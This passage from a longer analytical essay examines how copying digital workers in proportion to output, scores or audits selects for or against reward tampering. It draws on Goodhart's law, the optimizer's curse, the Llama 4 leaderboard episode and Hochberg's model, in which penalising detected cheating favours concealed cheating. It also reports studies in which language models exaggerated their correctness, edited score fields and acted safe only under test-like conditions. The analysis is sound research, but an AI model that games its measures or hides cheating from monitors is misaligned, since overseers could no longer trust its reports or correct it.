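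Human fatigue protects a body and mind that have to last for decades. Gwern mentions the endurance cyclist Jure Robič, who rode thousands of kilometres through elaborate hallucinations and eventually died while cycling. An employer has less reason to worry about exhaustion in a copy that will be deleted after an hour, because some damage may never appear. But fatigue may also be useful within that hour. On one theory Gwern discusses, it interrupts a task when something else might be a better use of the time, and people who suppress it with amphetamines can end up alphabetizing their bookcases. Muting fatigue would therefore help most in jobs where somebody else decides what the worker does next.

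Koene hopes that emulation will allow people to modify their reward functions gradually while keeping their survival-oriented behaviour. If they can, some of the modifications could amount to tampering for which s is close to zero, and competition would not remove them.

### Selection for output and selection of what comes with it

The philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection for a trait and selection of a trait helps to describe these cases. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) writes that there is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait if organisms that have it are fitter on average, whatever the reason. He illustrates this with a toy that sorts objects through holes. In the version told by Jerry Fodor, whom Sober is answering, the holes are round, the round marbles are all red, and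 the square ones are all other colours. Only red marbles get through, but the toy selects for roundness, because a round green marble would also have passed.

Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, use the same idea to argue that repeatedly training an AI against its detected failures selects for passing detection, even if compliant systems happen to result. When an employer looks only at output, there is selection against tampering, in Sober's causal sense, if tampering causes a worker to produce less and therefore to get fewer copies. This selection does not remove a tamperer that produces as much as its colleagues.

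Selection on output also favours mild tamperers over heavy ones. Suppose one third of a workforce has never tampered, one third loses 2 per cent of its output through tampering, and one third loses half. After ten rounds of copying in proportion to output, the untampered workers make up about 55 per cent, the mild tamperers about 45 per cent, and the heavy tamperers about one worker in 2,000. The share of tamperers has fallen from two thirds to less than half, and nearly all those left are hard to notice from their work, although none of them hid anything.

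An employer that judges workers only by output gives no advantage to those that hide their tampering. Hiding lowers output by an extra c, so a worker that hides its tampering declines faster than an open tamperer with the same s. Hiding can help a worker only if somebody audits the workers.

Tampering can also spread because it accompanies a useful trait. Suppose one saved state has a talent for accounting that makes it 5 per cent more productive than its rivals, but also a readiness to tamper that lowers its output by 2 per cent. Its net advantage is 2.9 per cent. If it starts with as many copies as a rival that has neither trait, its copies outnumber the rival's by about 17 to 1 after 100 rounds. This is selection of tampering but not selection for it, because the same worker would do better still without the readiness to tamper.

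Sexual reproduction mixes parents' genes, which can eventually separate a useful trait from a harmful one. Copying a digital worker's saved state keeps all its traits together, so a readiness to tamper will spread as far as the worker's talent does unless an engineer can edit it out. This matters more if a few lineages supply most of the workforce, as in Hanson's scenario.

Fodor denied that there could be laws about which traits selection favours, because being large, for instance, is no better in general than being small. Sober replies that such a law has to specify the environment, including the other traits in the population. It can then be a mathematical truth, as he thinks R. A. Fisher's theory of sex ratios is. The claim that competition removes tampering also has to specify the environment. It is true of employers that copy workers in proportion to output, provided that tampering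 lowers output and no new tampering appears. It may be false of an employer with a quota.

### Foxes bred for tameness

Selection on behaviour can nevertheless change what produces it. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia for tameness alone. In *Early Canid Domestication*, Trut (1999) describes how an experimenter offered each pup food by hand every month while trying to stroke it, and how each fox received a final score at seven or eight months. In later years the researchers let only 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females breed. They did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that any tameness would be inherited. By the sixth generation, some pups were whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters like dogs. Pups like these made up 18 per cent of the tenth generation and 35 per cent of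 the twentieth.

The foxes' hormones also changed, although nobody selected for them. Gulevich, Shikhevich and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of selection for behavior on the blood glucose level in foxes*, shut females in an animal carrier for ten minutes and measured cortisol, a stress hormone. It rose in foxes bred for aggression and in unselected foxes, but not in the tame ones, whose cortisol was also lower beforehand. Alexandrovich, Antonov and colleagues (2023), in *The expression profile of genes associated with behavior, stress, and adult neurogenesis*, had a person hold male foxes for 15 minutes. Cortisol rose in all three groups but least in the tame foxes, whose resting level did not differ significantly from that of unselected ones. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a comparison with ordinary Finnish farm foxes that found lower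 cortisol in the tame line and intermediate results in hybrids, as one would expect if the difference is inherited. The tame foxes therefore seem to be physiologically calmer, not just better at behaving calmly.

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) criticises the experiment and traces its foxes to Canadian fur farms whose animals were already unusually friendly. Belyaev was selecting from existing variation, which helps to explain the fast results. The populations were also small enough for chance to produce large genetic differences between them. Most of this criticism concerns physical features that supposedly came with tameness, such as floppy ears and white patches. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* cites several replies defending the experiment. Lord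 and colleagues accept that the selected foxes' differences in social development are inherited. But chance could have affected hormones too, since the measurements come from a single tame population.

Studies of rats give a further reason for caution. Alexandrovich and colleagues report that after more than sixty generations of similar selection, tame and aggressive rats no longer differed in their hormonal response to stress, possibly because the aggressive line had adapted. Two lines can evidently behave differently without differing in the hormonal response that once seemed to go with the behaviour.

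The fox result would carry over to digital workers if losing the desire to tamper were the easiest way to become more productive. A calm body may well be the easiest way for a month-old fox to behave calmly, since it can hardly know what the test is for. A digital worker has other ways to keep up its output, such as tampering only off shift or working hard to avoid deletion. If these don't reduce output, selection on output doesn't distinguish them from having no desire to tamper. Which one becomes common would then depend largely on the variation in the first saved states.

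The workers would also need a chance to tamper while the employer is measuring them. Belyaev's experimenters put a hand in front of every fox to see how it reacted. If they had bred the healthiest foxes without approaching any, they would have had no reason to expect tameness. Likewise, an employer who copies workers for their output while their settings are locked has no reason to expect that the copies won't tamper once the settings are unlocked.

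Domestication is worth taking seriously as a model because, as *The Selfish Machine* argues, people with foresight select AIs and may want them to be docile and obedient, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfish traits. Employers with such foresight could choose workers that leave their own rewards alone when given the chance to change them. They would have to test for this deliberately, as Belyaev did for tameness, because output alone may not reveal it.

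Selection on output might also change how workers feel in unwelcome ways. Breeding foxes for calmness produced foxes whose bodies respond less to stress. Similarly, an employer that favours workers who stay productive under pressure might end up with workers who feel less distress when things go wrong. That isn't tampering as long as success still feels better than failure. But the difference between the two feelings could shrink over many rounds, and selection on output would counteract this only once the work began to suffer.

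## Choosing the best-scoring worker and copying it

Even when an employer measures output accurately, selection does not remove tampering that barely reduces output. In practice, the employer would have only a score, such as the number of invoices a bookkeeper closed in a trial week, and perhaps an audit result. If it copies the highest-scoring worker, it selects partly for output and partly for anything else that raises scores.

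A Goodhart effect occurs when a measure becomes less closely linked to what it stands for once somebody uses it to choose. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people rely on them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Any of them could lead an employer to copy a worker that looks productive and untampered but isn't.

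### Four ways a good score can mislead

In the regressional kind, the measure contains error, so selecting for high scores also selects for favourable errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Among digital workers, a bookkeeper might tamper with its reward, lose 5 per cent of its output, and then happen to get an easy batch of invoices in its trial week. If the audit catches four in five open tamperers, this one has a one-in-five chance of passing. It could then rank first with a clean record, even though nobody tried to deceive the employer. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental kind because no inexact measure can avoid it.

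An extremal effect occurs when a relationship that holds among ordinary scores fails among extreme ones. Suppose an employer notices that bookkeepers whose reward signal seldom dips make fewer mistakes, and so treats a steady signal as a sign of a healthy worker. This is correct for most workers, but the steadiest signal among a thousand candidates may belong to one that has fixed its reward at the maximum and works hard only to stay switched on. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as selection gets stronger.

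Causal effects come from changing the measured trait directly instead of just selecting by it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the length of a chatbot's answers as an example. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. Bookkeepers that report their own mistakes may be less likely to have tampered, because both habits come from caring about mistakes. If an employer edits a saved state so that its copies report more mistakes, the copies may not care about mistakes any more than before, and a tampered worker with this edit would look conscientious.

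The adversarial kind requires somebody with different goals who knows the measure. A seller of copies might learn that a buyer interviews every worker for ten minutes about tampering, give thousands of variants the same interview, and offer the one that does best. The worker could also be the adversary, if it wants more copies of itself and prepares its answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not study this kind because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their measure deliberately. More recently, in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained language models in four environments with loopholes, and the models learned to change an exposed score field, to exaggerate how many of their answers were correct, and to appear safe only in situations that resembled tests. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved.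 Because the researchers put the loopholes there, the experiment shows that models can find such strategies but not how often they would find them at work.

### The best of a thousand

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that even when a measure is unbiased, the option with the highest estimated value will on average turn out worse than its estimate. If three workers are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the best score will on average be 0.85 too high. The same happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the average winning bid was $10.01. Choosing the best-looking option need not be a bad decision, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's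 curse* (2026), but it is a mistake to believe its estimate.

To estimate the size of the effect, suppose an employer tests 1,000 digital bookkeepers that reconcile 100 accounts a day on average, then copies the one with the highest score. Each score is the bookkeeper's true output, V, plus a gaming component, G, which is everything that raises the score without raising output. V and G are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10.

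Variances add, so the standard deviation of the scores is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, by the methods in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The standard deviation here is 14.1, so the winner scores about 3.24 × 14.1 ≈ 46 above average.

V contributes 100 of the total variance of 200, so on average half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean is real. The winner's true output is about 23 above average.

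If the standard deviation of G is 20 instead, the scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 20²), or about 22.4, and the winner scores about 72 above average. V contributes only 100 of the total variance of 500, so a fifth of the winner's lead, or about 14.5, comes from V.

| Standard deviation of G | Winner's score above average | Winner's true output above average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 |
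| 10 | 46 | 23 |
| 20 | 72 | 14.5 |
| 40 | 134 | 8 |

When candidates differ more in gaming, the winner scores higher but is actually worse. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which in this example means multiplying the winner's lead by the share of the variance that comes from V. When all the candidates come from one pool, the correction changes how good the employer expects the winner to be, but not which worker the employer picks. It can, however, change the choice between pools. If one seller's best worker scores 46 above average in a pool where G has a standard deviation of 10, and another's scores 72 above average in a pool where G has a standard deviation of 20, the first worker is the better buy. An employer who compares raw scores will choose the second, and so reward the seller whose workers game more.

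This example is fairly mild because it assumes normal distributions, so testing more candidates still leads to a better worker. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result depends on how common very large errors are. With normal errors, the correlation between the measure and the goal weakens only slowly as selection gets stricter. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in the goal, the correlation among the top scorers can become negative, and stricter selection then does harm.

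Even a rare trick can produce such harm. Suppose that V and G both have a standard deviation of 10, as before, but one candidate in 1,000 has also found a way to add 200 to its score. On average, the best scorer among 100 candidates is then about 16 better than an ordinary worker, but the best scorer among 1,000 is less than 10 better. This is because the larger group has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one worker with the trick, and a worker with the trick will almost certainly get the highest score.

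### Luck and inherited gaming

The calculation is the same whatever G consists of, but the source of G matters a great deal once the employer starts making copies. Suppose the winner in the first example takes the test again. If its extra 23 points came from luck, such as an easy batch of invoices, its second score will average only 23 above the mean, and the employer will learn that the first score was too high. If they came from a disposition to game the test, such as closing difficult invoices without checking them, the second score will again be about 46 above the mean. Every copy would score about the same, because it inherits the disposition.

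If an employer tested all 1,000 candidates twice, gaming would affect each candidate's score almost identically both times, and the employer might conclude that the test had hardly any error. The Bayesian correction would then fail too, because an employer who estimated the error from differences between repeated scores would have no reason to discount the winner's lead.

Some luck also remains when a retest uses the same questions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept the best version if it beat the current one on a small test. Each run used the same test questions throughout. With 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the test than on questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The final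 instructions had been selected partly because the test questions suited them, so they would have done well on those questions again.

| What raised the score | Same test again | New questions of the same type | Independent check of the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck on the day | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Questions that happened to suit the worker | Misses it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
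| A disposition to game this type of test | Misses it | Misses it | Reveals it, unless the same trick works there |

Testing on new questions is a simple remedy where luck is the problem. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. However, the check has to measure performance rather than predict it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines studies that use a statistical model to predict how well a chosen policy would do. Training that model on separate data does not rule out false gains, even when the data come from a randomised trial. An employer that used a second model to predict a worker's future output could repeat the original mistake.

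Copying also makes rare dispositions common quickly. *Decision System Engineering* notes that when bidders have different biases, the auction selects for bias as well as noise. Suppose true output and luck each have a standard deviation of 10, and one candidate in 20 is disposed to game its score, which adds 30 points to it. The best scorer among 1,000 candidates will have this disposition about 98 per cent of the time. If the employer fills its workforce with copies of the winner, a disposition found in 5 per cent of candidates will probably spread to every worker in a single copying decision. Gradual selection on small differences in output can take hundreds of rounds to produce the same change.

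A firm that hired a thousand different people using the same test would also hire some who had gamed it, but their errors would partly cancel out, and differences between colleagues might make the firm suspicious. Copies of one worker all have the same fault, so comparing them with each other doesn't reveal it. In the example where G has a standard deviation of 20, the winner has about a 1 in 20 chance of being less productive than the average candidate, in which case the whole workforce is too.

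Gaming can spread among existing models even without exact copying. In experiments described in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a teacher model learned to exploit a loophole, and student models trained on its outputs picked up the exploit. In several cases the exploit was less persistent in the students than in models that had learned it through reinforcement learning, but it would be as persistent in an exact copy as in the original.

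### The 27 variants before Llama 4

AI companies already choose among variants of a model and then run many copies of the one they pick. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, describes this as selection among models and gives Meta's preparations for Llama 4 as an example. Meta used Chatbot Arena, a public website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site scores each model from these votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in the month before it released Llama 4. Companies could test several variants and publish the score of only one.

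To see how much luck could affect scores, Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked for the AI company Cohere, submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If those margins are 95 per cent intervals, the top score among 27 identical models would be roughly 20 points too high on average.

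Arena, the company that runs the site, pointed out in reply that the margins of error of the two scores overlap and that voting never stops. By its calculation, choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in. Arena also promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes after release, if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, criticises a simulation in which Singh and colleagues found much larger gains. The simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and Arena thinks a benchmark is meant to identify the variant that is really best. The simulated gains are also hard to interpret because Singh and colleagues give about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants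 in another.

Arena's argument holds when a high score comes from luck, but new votes can't correct a preference that the voters share. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, customised to appeal to human voters. Its answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. It came second on the leaderboard, but fell to fifth when the site adjusted for style, such as length and formatting. People did prefer its answers, so more votes of the same kind would have confirmed its position. Whether this counts as gaming depends on what a customer wants, since the style may please someone who enjoys chatting with the model but is no use to someone who needs correct accounts.

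The version that Meta released publicly ranked 32nd. Most of the drop from second place therefore came from a simpler problem. Customers received a different model from the one voters had ranked. A buyer of digital workers would face the same problem if they tested one saved state and received copies of another. The Decoder warns that score differences between neighbouring models were often marginal, so the ranks exaggerate the gap. On Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which uses an index based on many benchmarks, the model ranked 15th of 101 at its release.

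The case shows how a company can choose among variants using a public measure, but not how much Meta gained by doing so. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private variants' scores, and deliberate tuning for voters may have mattered more than picking the best of 27. Yann LeCun later admitted, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the published results were "fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The team had used different models for different benchmarks, so a buyer who looked at all the scores together would have wrongly expected a single model to perform that well on all of them.

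### What measurement on the job can correct

Arena's reply is one version of a more general objection that employers keep measuring performance after they hire. An employer that chooses a worker based on a trial week will soon see how the copies perform on the job. If half of the winner's lead of 46 was luck, a thousand copies will reconcile about 123,000 accounts a day instead of the expected 146,000. Good and bad days largely cancel out across so many copies, so the employer could discover the shortfall within a day or two and choose again.

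The objection is right about luck, and also about tricks that work only in the trial. A bookkeeper that had memorised the answers for the trial invoices would do no better than its true ability on new ones. Measuring output on the job would also reveal that a seller had delivered copies of the wrong saved state, if those copies produced noticeably less.

The employer corrects much less if it uses the same measure at work as in the trial. If the winner closes difficult invoices without checking them, the employer will count about 146,000 closed invoices a day, as predicted from the trial, although only 123,000 are correct. The correction has to come from somebody who measures something else, such as a supplier who complains about a missing payment. If the first complaint arrives after 30 days, the copies will already have made about 690,000 incorrect entries.

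An inflated score can also protect the winner from better rivals. Suppose the winner scored 146 but its true output is 123. An honest applicant whose score and true output are both 130 is a better bookkeeper, but it will lose if the employer compares their scores. Hu and Tang describe a possible effect of this kind, which they call lock-in. In their experiments, every challenger tested on the same questions had to compete with the current instruction's lucky score, and almost none of the later candidates clearly beat that instruction on new questions. Most of those candidates were worse, though, so the experiments don't show how many real improvements lock-in prevented. New questions would remove the winner's unfair advantage if it came from luck, but not if the winner games every test of that type.

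Continuing to measure workers also selects among them again. Employers will drop lineages whose tricks fail at work and make more copies of those whose tricks succeed there too. Suppose half the gaming lineages on the market can game only the trial and the other half can game the daily count as well. Once employers have replaced the workers that disappointed them, only the second type of gaming lineage will remain, and its records at work will be as good as its test scores.

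## When audits favour tamperers that hide

Measuring output gives an employer little protection against mild tampering, so the employer may also audit its workers and stop copying any that the audit flags. The worry is that this will fill the workforce with tamperers that hide. That could mean that hiders get more copies than open tamperers, that they get more copies than workers that have never tampered, or that they make up a growing share of the workforce. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

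### One thousand candidates

Suppose an employer audits 1,000 candidates, of whom 900 have never tampered, 90 tamper openly, and 10 tamper and hide it. The audit flags 1 per cent of the workers who have never tampered, 95 per cent of the open tamperers and 5 per cent of the hiders. The employer rejects every flagged worker, then audits the rest again. On average, the numbers change as follows.

| | At the start | After one audit | After two | After three |
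|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered workers | 900 | 891 | 882 | 873 |
| Open tamperers | 90 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Hiders | 10 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| Tamperers as a share of all workers | 10% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Hiders as a share of tamperers | 10% | 68% | 98% | 99.9% |
| Hiders as a share of all workers | 1.00% | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.97% |

The first audit cuts tamperers from 10 per cent of the workers to about 1.5 per cent. The share of tamperers that hide rises from 10 per cent to 68 per cent, because the audit removes most of the open ones. There are slightly fewer hiders than before, and their number has also fallen relative to untampered workers, which pass each audit 99 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for hiders. An employer that studied only the tamperers it had missed might wrongly conclude that the audit had created more hiders.

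The hiders' share of the whole workforce rises briefly because the open tamperers are disappearing. Once hardly any open tamperers are left, it starts to fall, and the ratio of hiders to untampered workers then halves about every 17 rounds. Hiding can become steadily more common only if hiders get more copies than untampered workers or untampered workers keep turning into hiders.

Repeated audits also become wasteful. In the third audit, the employer rejects about 20 untampered workers for each hider it catches.

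### Hochberg's model of cheating

The most detailed argument that correction can select for concealment is about reward hacking during training. Hochberg models a developer that trains an AI on a series of tasks, some of which are impossible to solve honestly. On each task the AI can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat and conceal it, or report that the task is impossible. Solving a task earns a reward of 1, and at first cheating earns the same.

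Honest work on a solvable task subtracts e from the reward, cheating subtracts k, and concealing the cheating subtracts a further c. An honest AI gives up on an impossible task, with no reward and no deduction. A monitor detects open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with a lower probability, d_K. During training, an action becomes more frequent as long as its net reward is higher than the average of all four actions, which is also how biologists model natural selection.

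Hochberg illustrates the model with e = 0.05, k = 0.01, c = 0.02, d_O = 0.9 and d_K = 0.1. Before the developer responds to the cheating, open cheating yields 0.99, concealed cheating 0.97 and honest work on a solvable task 0.95, so open cheating spreads to every task.

Now suppose the developer withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating. Open cheating then pays 1 − d_O − k, and concealed cheating pays 1 − d_K − c − k. Concealed cheating pays more if

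d_O − d_K > c.

Tamperers gain by hiding if the penalty they avoid is larger than the loss hiding causes them. In the example, hiding avoids an expected penalty of 0.8 and causes a loss of only 0.02.

This condition compares concealed cheating only with open cheating. Whether concealed cheating also beats honesty depends on the task. It pays 0.87 in the example, which is less than the 0.95 for honest work on a solvable task, so there the penalty makes the AI honest again. On an impossible task the honest choice pays nothing, and concealed cheating wins unless

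d_K > 1 − c − k.

To make cheating worse than giving up, the monitor would have to catch more than 97 per cent of concealed cheating. If it caught 90 per cent, cheating would still have a payoff of 0.07.

An AI may not know which tasks are impossible. If it thinks a task has a probability w of being impossible, it can expect (1 − w)(1 − e) from honest work. In the example, this falls below 0.87 once w exceeds about 8 per cent, so an AI that puts w at even one in ten does better by cheating and hiding it. Concealed cheating can therefore spread to tasks that the AI could have solved.

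The penalty may seem to the developer to have worked. If 30 per cent of the tasks are impossible and the AI always knows which ones, it ends up cheating on all the impossible ones, but the monitor flags only 3 per cent of all tasks, down from 29 per cent when the penalty began. Hochberg suggests checking the same work with a second monitor that plays no part in training. If the second monitor catches 60 per cent of concealed cheating, it will flag 18 per cent of all tasks, and the difference between the two rates reveals the hidden cheating. The check fails if the tricks that fool the first monitor also fool the second.

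### Penalties, repairs and paid reports

Hochberg compares the penalty with two other responses. The developer can remove the reward for all cheating, detected or not, for instance by repairing the flawed test that allows it. Or it can keep the penalty and reward the AI for reporting that a task is impossible. The table gives the payoffs in his example, with a reward of 1 for each correct report.

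| Action | Before any response | Penalty for detected cheating | No reward for cheating | Penalty and paid reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Giving up on an impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.99 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.97 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| Correct report of an impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

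Adding a penalty each time the monitor flags the AI makes hiding even more attractive compared with open cheating, because hiding avoids most of the penalties. Concealed cheating earns less than giving up only if this penalty is more than 8.7 times the reward for solving a task. If the monitor also flags 5 per cent of honest work, the penalty must exceed 17.4 times the reward. If it flags honest work at least as often as concealed cheating, no penalty is large enough.

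Removing the reward works better, because hiding then takes effort and brings no benefit. However, a developer can repair only the flaws that its monitors detect. Hochberg therefore warns that repairs may also favour the kinds of cheating that monitors miss.

Rewarding the AI for reporting that a task is impossible gives it an honest way to earn something from such a task, but the reward has to exceed the 0.87 that concealed cheating earns. If the reward is almost as large as the one for solving a task, the AI may report solvable tasks as impossible, so the developer has to check some of the reports and withhold the reward for false ones.

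The best rate of checking is hard to find because it depends on how often the monitor misses concealed cheating, which the developer can't work out from the monitor's own flags. If the developer checks 20 per cent of reports that a task is impossible, an AI that thinks the chance of this is between about 8 and 35 per cent still does best by cheating and hiding it, because its report might turn out to be false and go unrewarded. Checking only 14 per cent would remove this temptation, but the AI would then report some tasks that it could have solved. If the developer checks fewer than 5 per cent, a false report earns more reward than honest work even when the AI knows that it can solve the task.

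The timing of the payment and the penalty also matters. Hochberg simulated a single small neural network that handled all the tasks. When the payment and the penalty began together, the network was still secretly cheating on impossible tasks at the end of 50 of 100 runs. When the payment came first, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reports.

These conditions are exact only within the model. Hochberg notes that nobody has tested whether they apply to training language models, and the published training runs he reanalysed did not measure the costs that the conditions depend on.

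### Tampering earns nothing from the employer

The result depends on an undetected cheat earning the same reward as an honest success. If a bookkeeper marks an impossible invoice as settled, the employer counts one more settled invoice and may order more copies of that bookkeeper. If the bookkeeper instead sets its own reward to the maximum, the count stays the same and its lineage gains no copies. A worker that tampers with its own reward therefore has far less than the advantage of 0.87 over 0 that makes concealed cheating spread in Hochberg's model.

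Hochberg does not apply the model to copied workers. The following adaptation is only an illustration, and its values are invented. Suppose an employer audits every worker once per round, makes no copies of those that the audit flags, and copies the rest in proportion to their output. The fitness of each kind of worker is then:

- Untampered: 1 − f
- Open tamperer: (1 − s)(1 − d_O)
- Concealed tamperer: (1 − s − c)(1 − d_K)

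Suppose tampering reduces output by 2 per cent (s = 0.02) and hiding it reduces output by a further 1 per cent (c = 0.01). The audit flags 90 per cent of open tamperers, 5 per cent of concealed ones and 1 per cent of untampered workers. Fitness is then 0.99 for untampered workers, 0.10 for open tamperers and 0.92 for concealed ones. Concealed tamperers get more than nine times as many copies as open tamperers, but about 7 per cent fewer than untampered workers.

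If no new tampering appeared, the hiders would slowly disappear, falling from half the workforce to 1 per cent in about 64 rounds. If 1 per cent of untampered workers start concealed tampering in each round, the hiders' share settles at a level that follows from the same reasoning as the earlier result u/s. The loss of output, s, is replaced by the hiders' whole disadvantage against untampered workers, including the risk that the audit catches them:

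0.01 / (1 − 0.9215/0.99) ≈ 0.14.

About 14 per cent of the workforce would be concealed tamperers. The table shows how this changes with the quality of the audit.

| Hiders flagged (d_K) | Untampered workers flagged (f) | Copies of a hider for each copy of an untampered worker | Long-run share of hiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.49 | 2% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.93 | 14% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.97 | 33% |
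| 1% | 5% | 1.01 | 100% |

Even a poor audit can reduce tampering. If the employer held no audits and 1 per cent of workers started tampering openly each round, the share of tamperers would settle at half the workforce. An audit that catches one hider in twenty reduces this to about a seventh, even if every new tamperer hides. An audit that flags hiders no more often than honest workers still reduces it to a third, but only because hiding uses up some output.

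The model describes copying more literally than it describes training. As Hochberg points out, an AI in training has no genes and does not reproduce, and training can both create new ways to hide and favour existing ones. Copying can only favour hiders that already exist, but it can do so quickly even when they are rare. In Hochberg's simulations of training, concealed cheating took over after a median of 250 updates when it began at 1 per cent of actions, and after 18,450 when it began at 0.1 per cent. Among the copied workers in the illustration, the ratio of hiders to open tamperers grows by the same factor each round, however few hiders there are. If there were a tenth as many hiders at the start, they would outnumber open tamperers only about one round later.

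The illustration also assumes that each worker passes or fails the audit independently. Copies of one saved state may instead pass or fail together, because they all hide the same edit in the same place. If an audit has a 5 per cent chance each round of exposing a whole lineage, the lineage has a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten rounds but less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving a hundred. Concealed tampering would then last only if it kept arising in new lineages.

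A lineage could reduce this shared risk if its copies behaved differently. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which every copy must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80 per cent of rounds, only copies that complete the task reproduce, and in the other 20 per cent, only copies that follow the rule do. If all the copies choose the task, the lineage dies out in the first round in which only rule-followers reproduce. It grows fastest in the long run if 80 per cent of the copies choose the task and 20 per cent follow the rule. By similar reasoning, a lineage in which only some copies tamper might outlast one in which they all do.

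### When a hider can beat an honest worker

Tampering and reward hacking coincide when changing the worker's own reward also changes the employer's measure. This is normal during training and could also happen at work. Suppose an employer finds it too expensive to check its accounts, so it copies bookkeepers in proportion to the average reward in their logs, assuming that good work produces high reward. An untampered bookkeeper averages 0.8 and a tamperer averages 1. If an audit flags 5 per cent of tamperers and 1 per cent of the others, fitness is 0.95 for a tamperer and 0.79 for an untampered worker. Tamperers would grow from 1 per cent of the workforce to half in about 25 rounds of copying.

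Tampering can also raise measured output directly, as it does for the bookkeeper that no longer feels the pain of making mistakes. Say the tampering raises its measured output by 3 per cent and hiding the edit reduces it by 1 per cent. The bookkeeper then does better than an untampered worker if the audit catches 1 per cent of workers that hide such edits (1.01 against 0.99), but worse if it catches 5 per cent (0.97 against 0.99).

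A worker disposed to take any available shortcut to reward may both tamper with its own reward signal and close invoices without checking them. If the unchecked invoices add 10 per cent to its count, that outweighs the 3 per cent it loses by tampering and hiding. An audit that catches 5 per cent of such workers would then not stop them from spreading.

Hiders can also win without any of these links if the audit wrongly flags too many untampered workers. In the last row of the table, it flags 5 per cent of untampered workers and only 1 per cent of hiders. An interview could produce this result if untampered workers admit that they have been tempted to edit their reward, while hiders have rehearsed a more reassuring answer. With an advantage of only about 1 per cent per round, hiders would grow from 1 per cent of the workforce to half in about 426 rounds, even if no other worker started to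 tamper.

If tampering and hiding together reduce a worker's output by 3 per cent, selection favours tamperers that hide only if the audit flags untampered workers at least about 3 percentage points more often than it flags hiders. Under a quota that hiders can still meet, their lost output doesn't count against them, so selection favours them if the audit flags untampered workers even slightly more often.

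### Why scrutiny fades

Audits cost money, and they find less as tampering becomes rare. The economist Robert Frank built this into a model of honesty in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), where he asks whether a self-interested person would want a conscience. A blush may give away a lie, but people known to blush have an advantage in situations that require trust.

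The Japanese-language review *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか* (鵜野, 2021) gives a numerical example of the model. Honest and dishonest people form pairs for a single venture in which nobody can punish cheating afterwards. Two honest partners get 3 each. A cheat with an honest partner gets 4 and leaves the partner with 1. Two cheats get 2 each, and anyone can also get 2 from a safer venture that requires no trust. People's expressions and tone of voice reveal something of their character, but unreliably.

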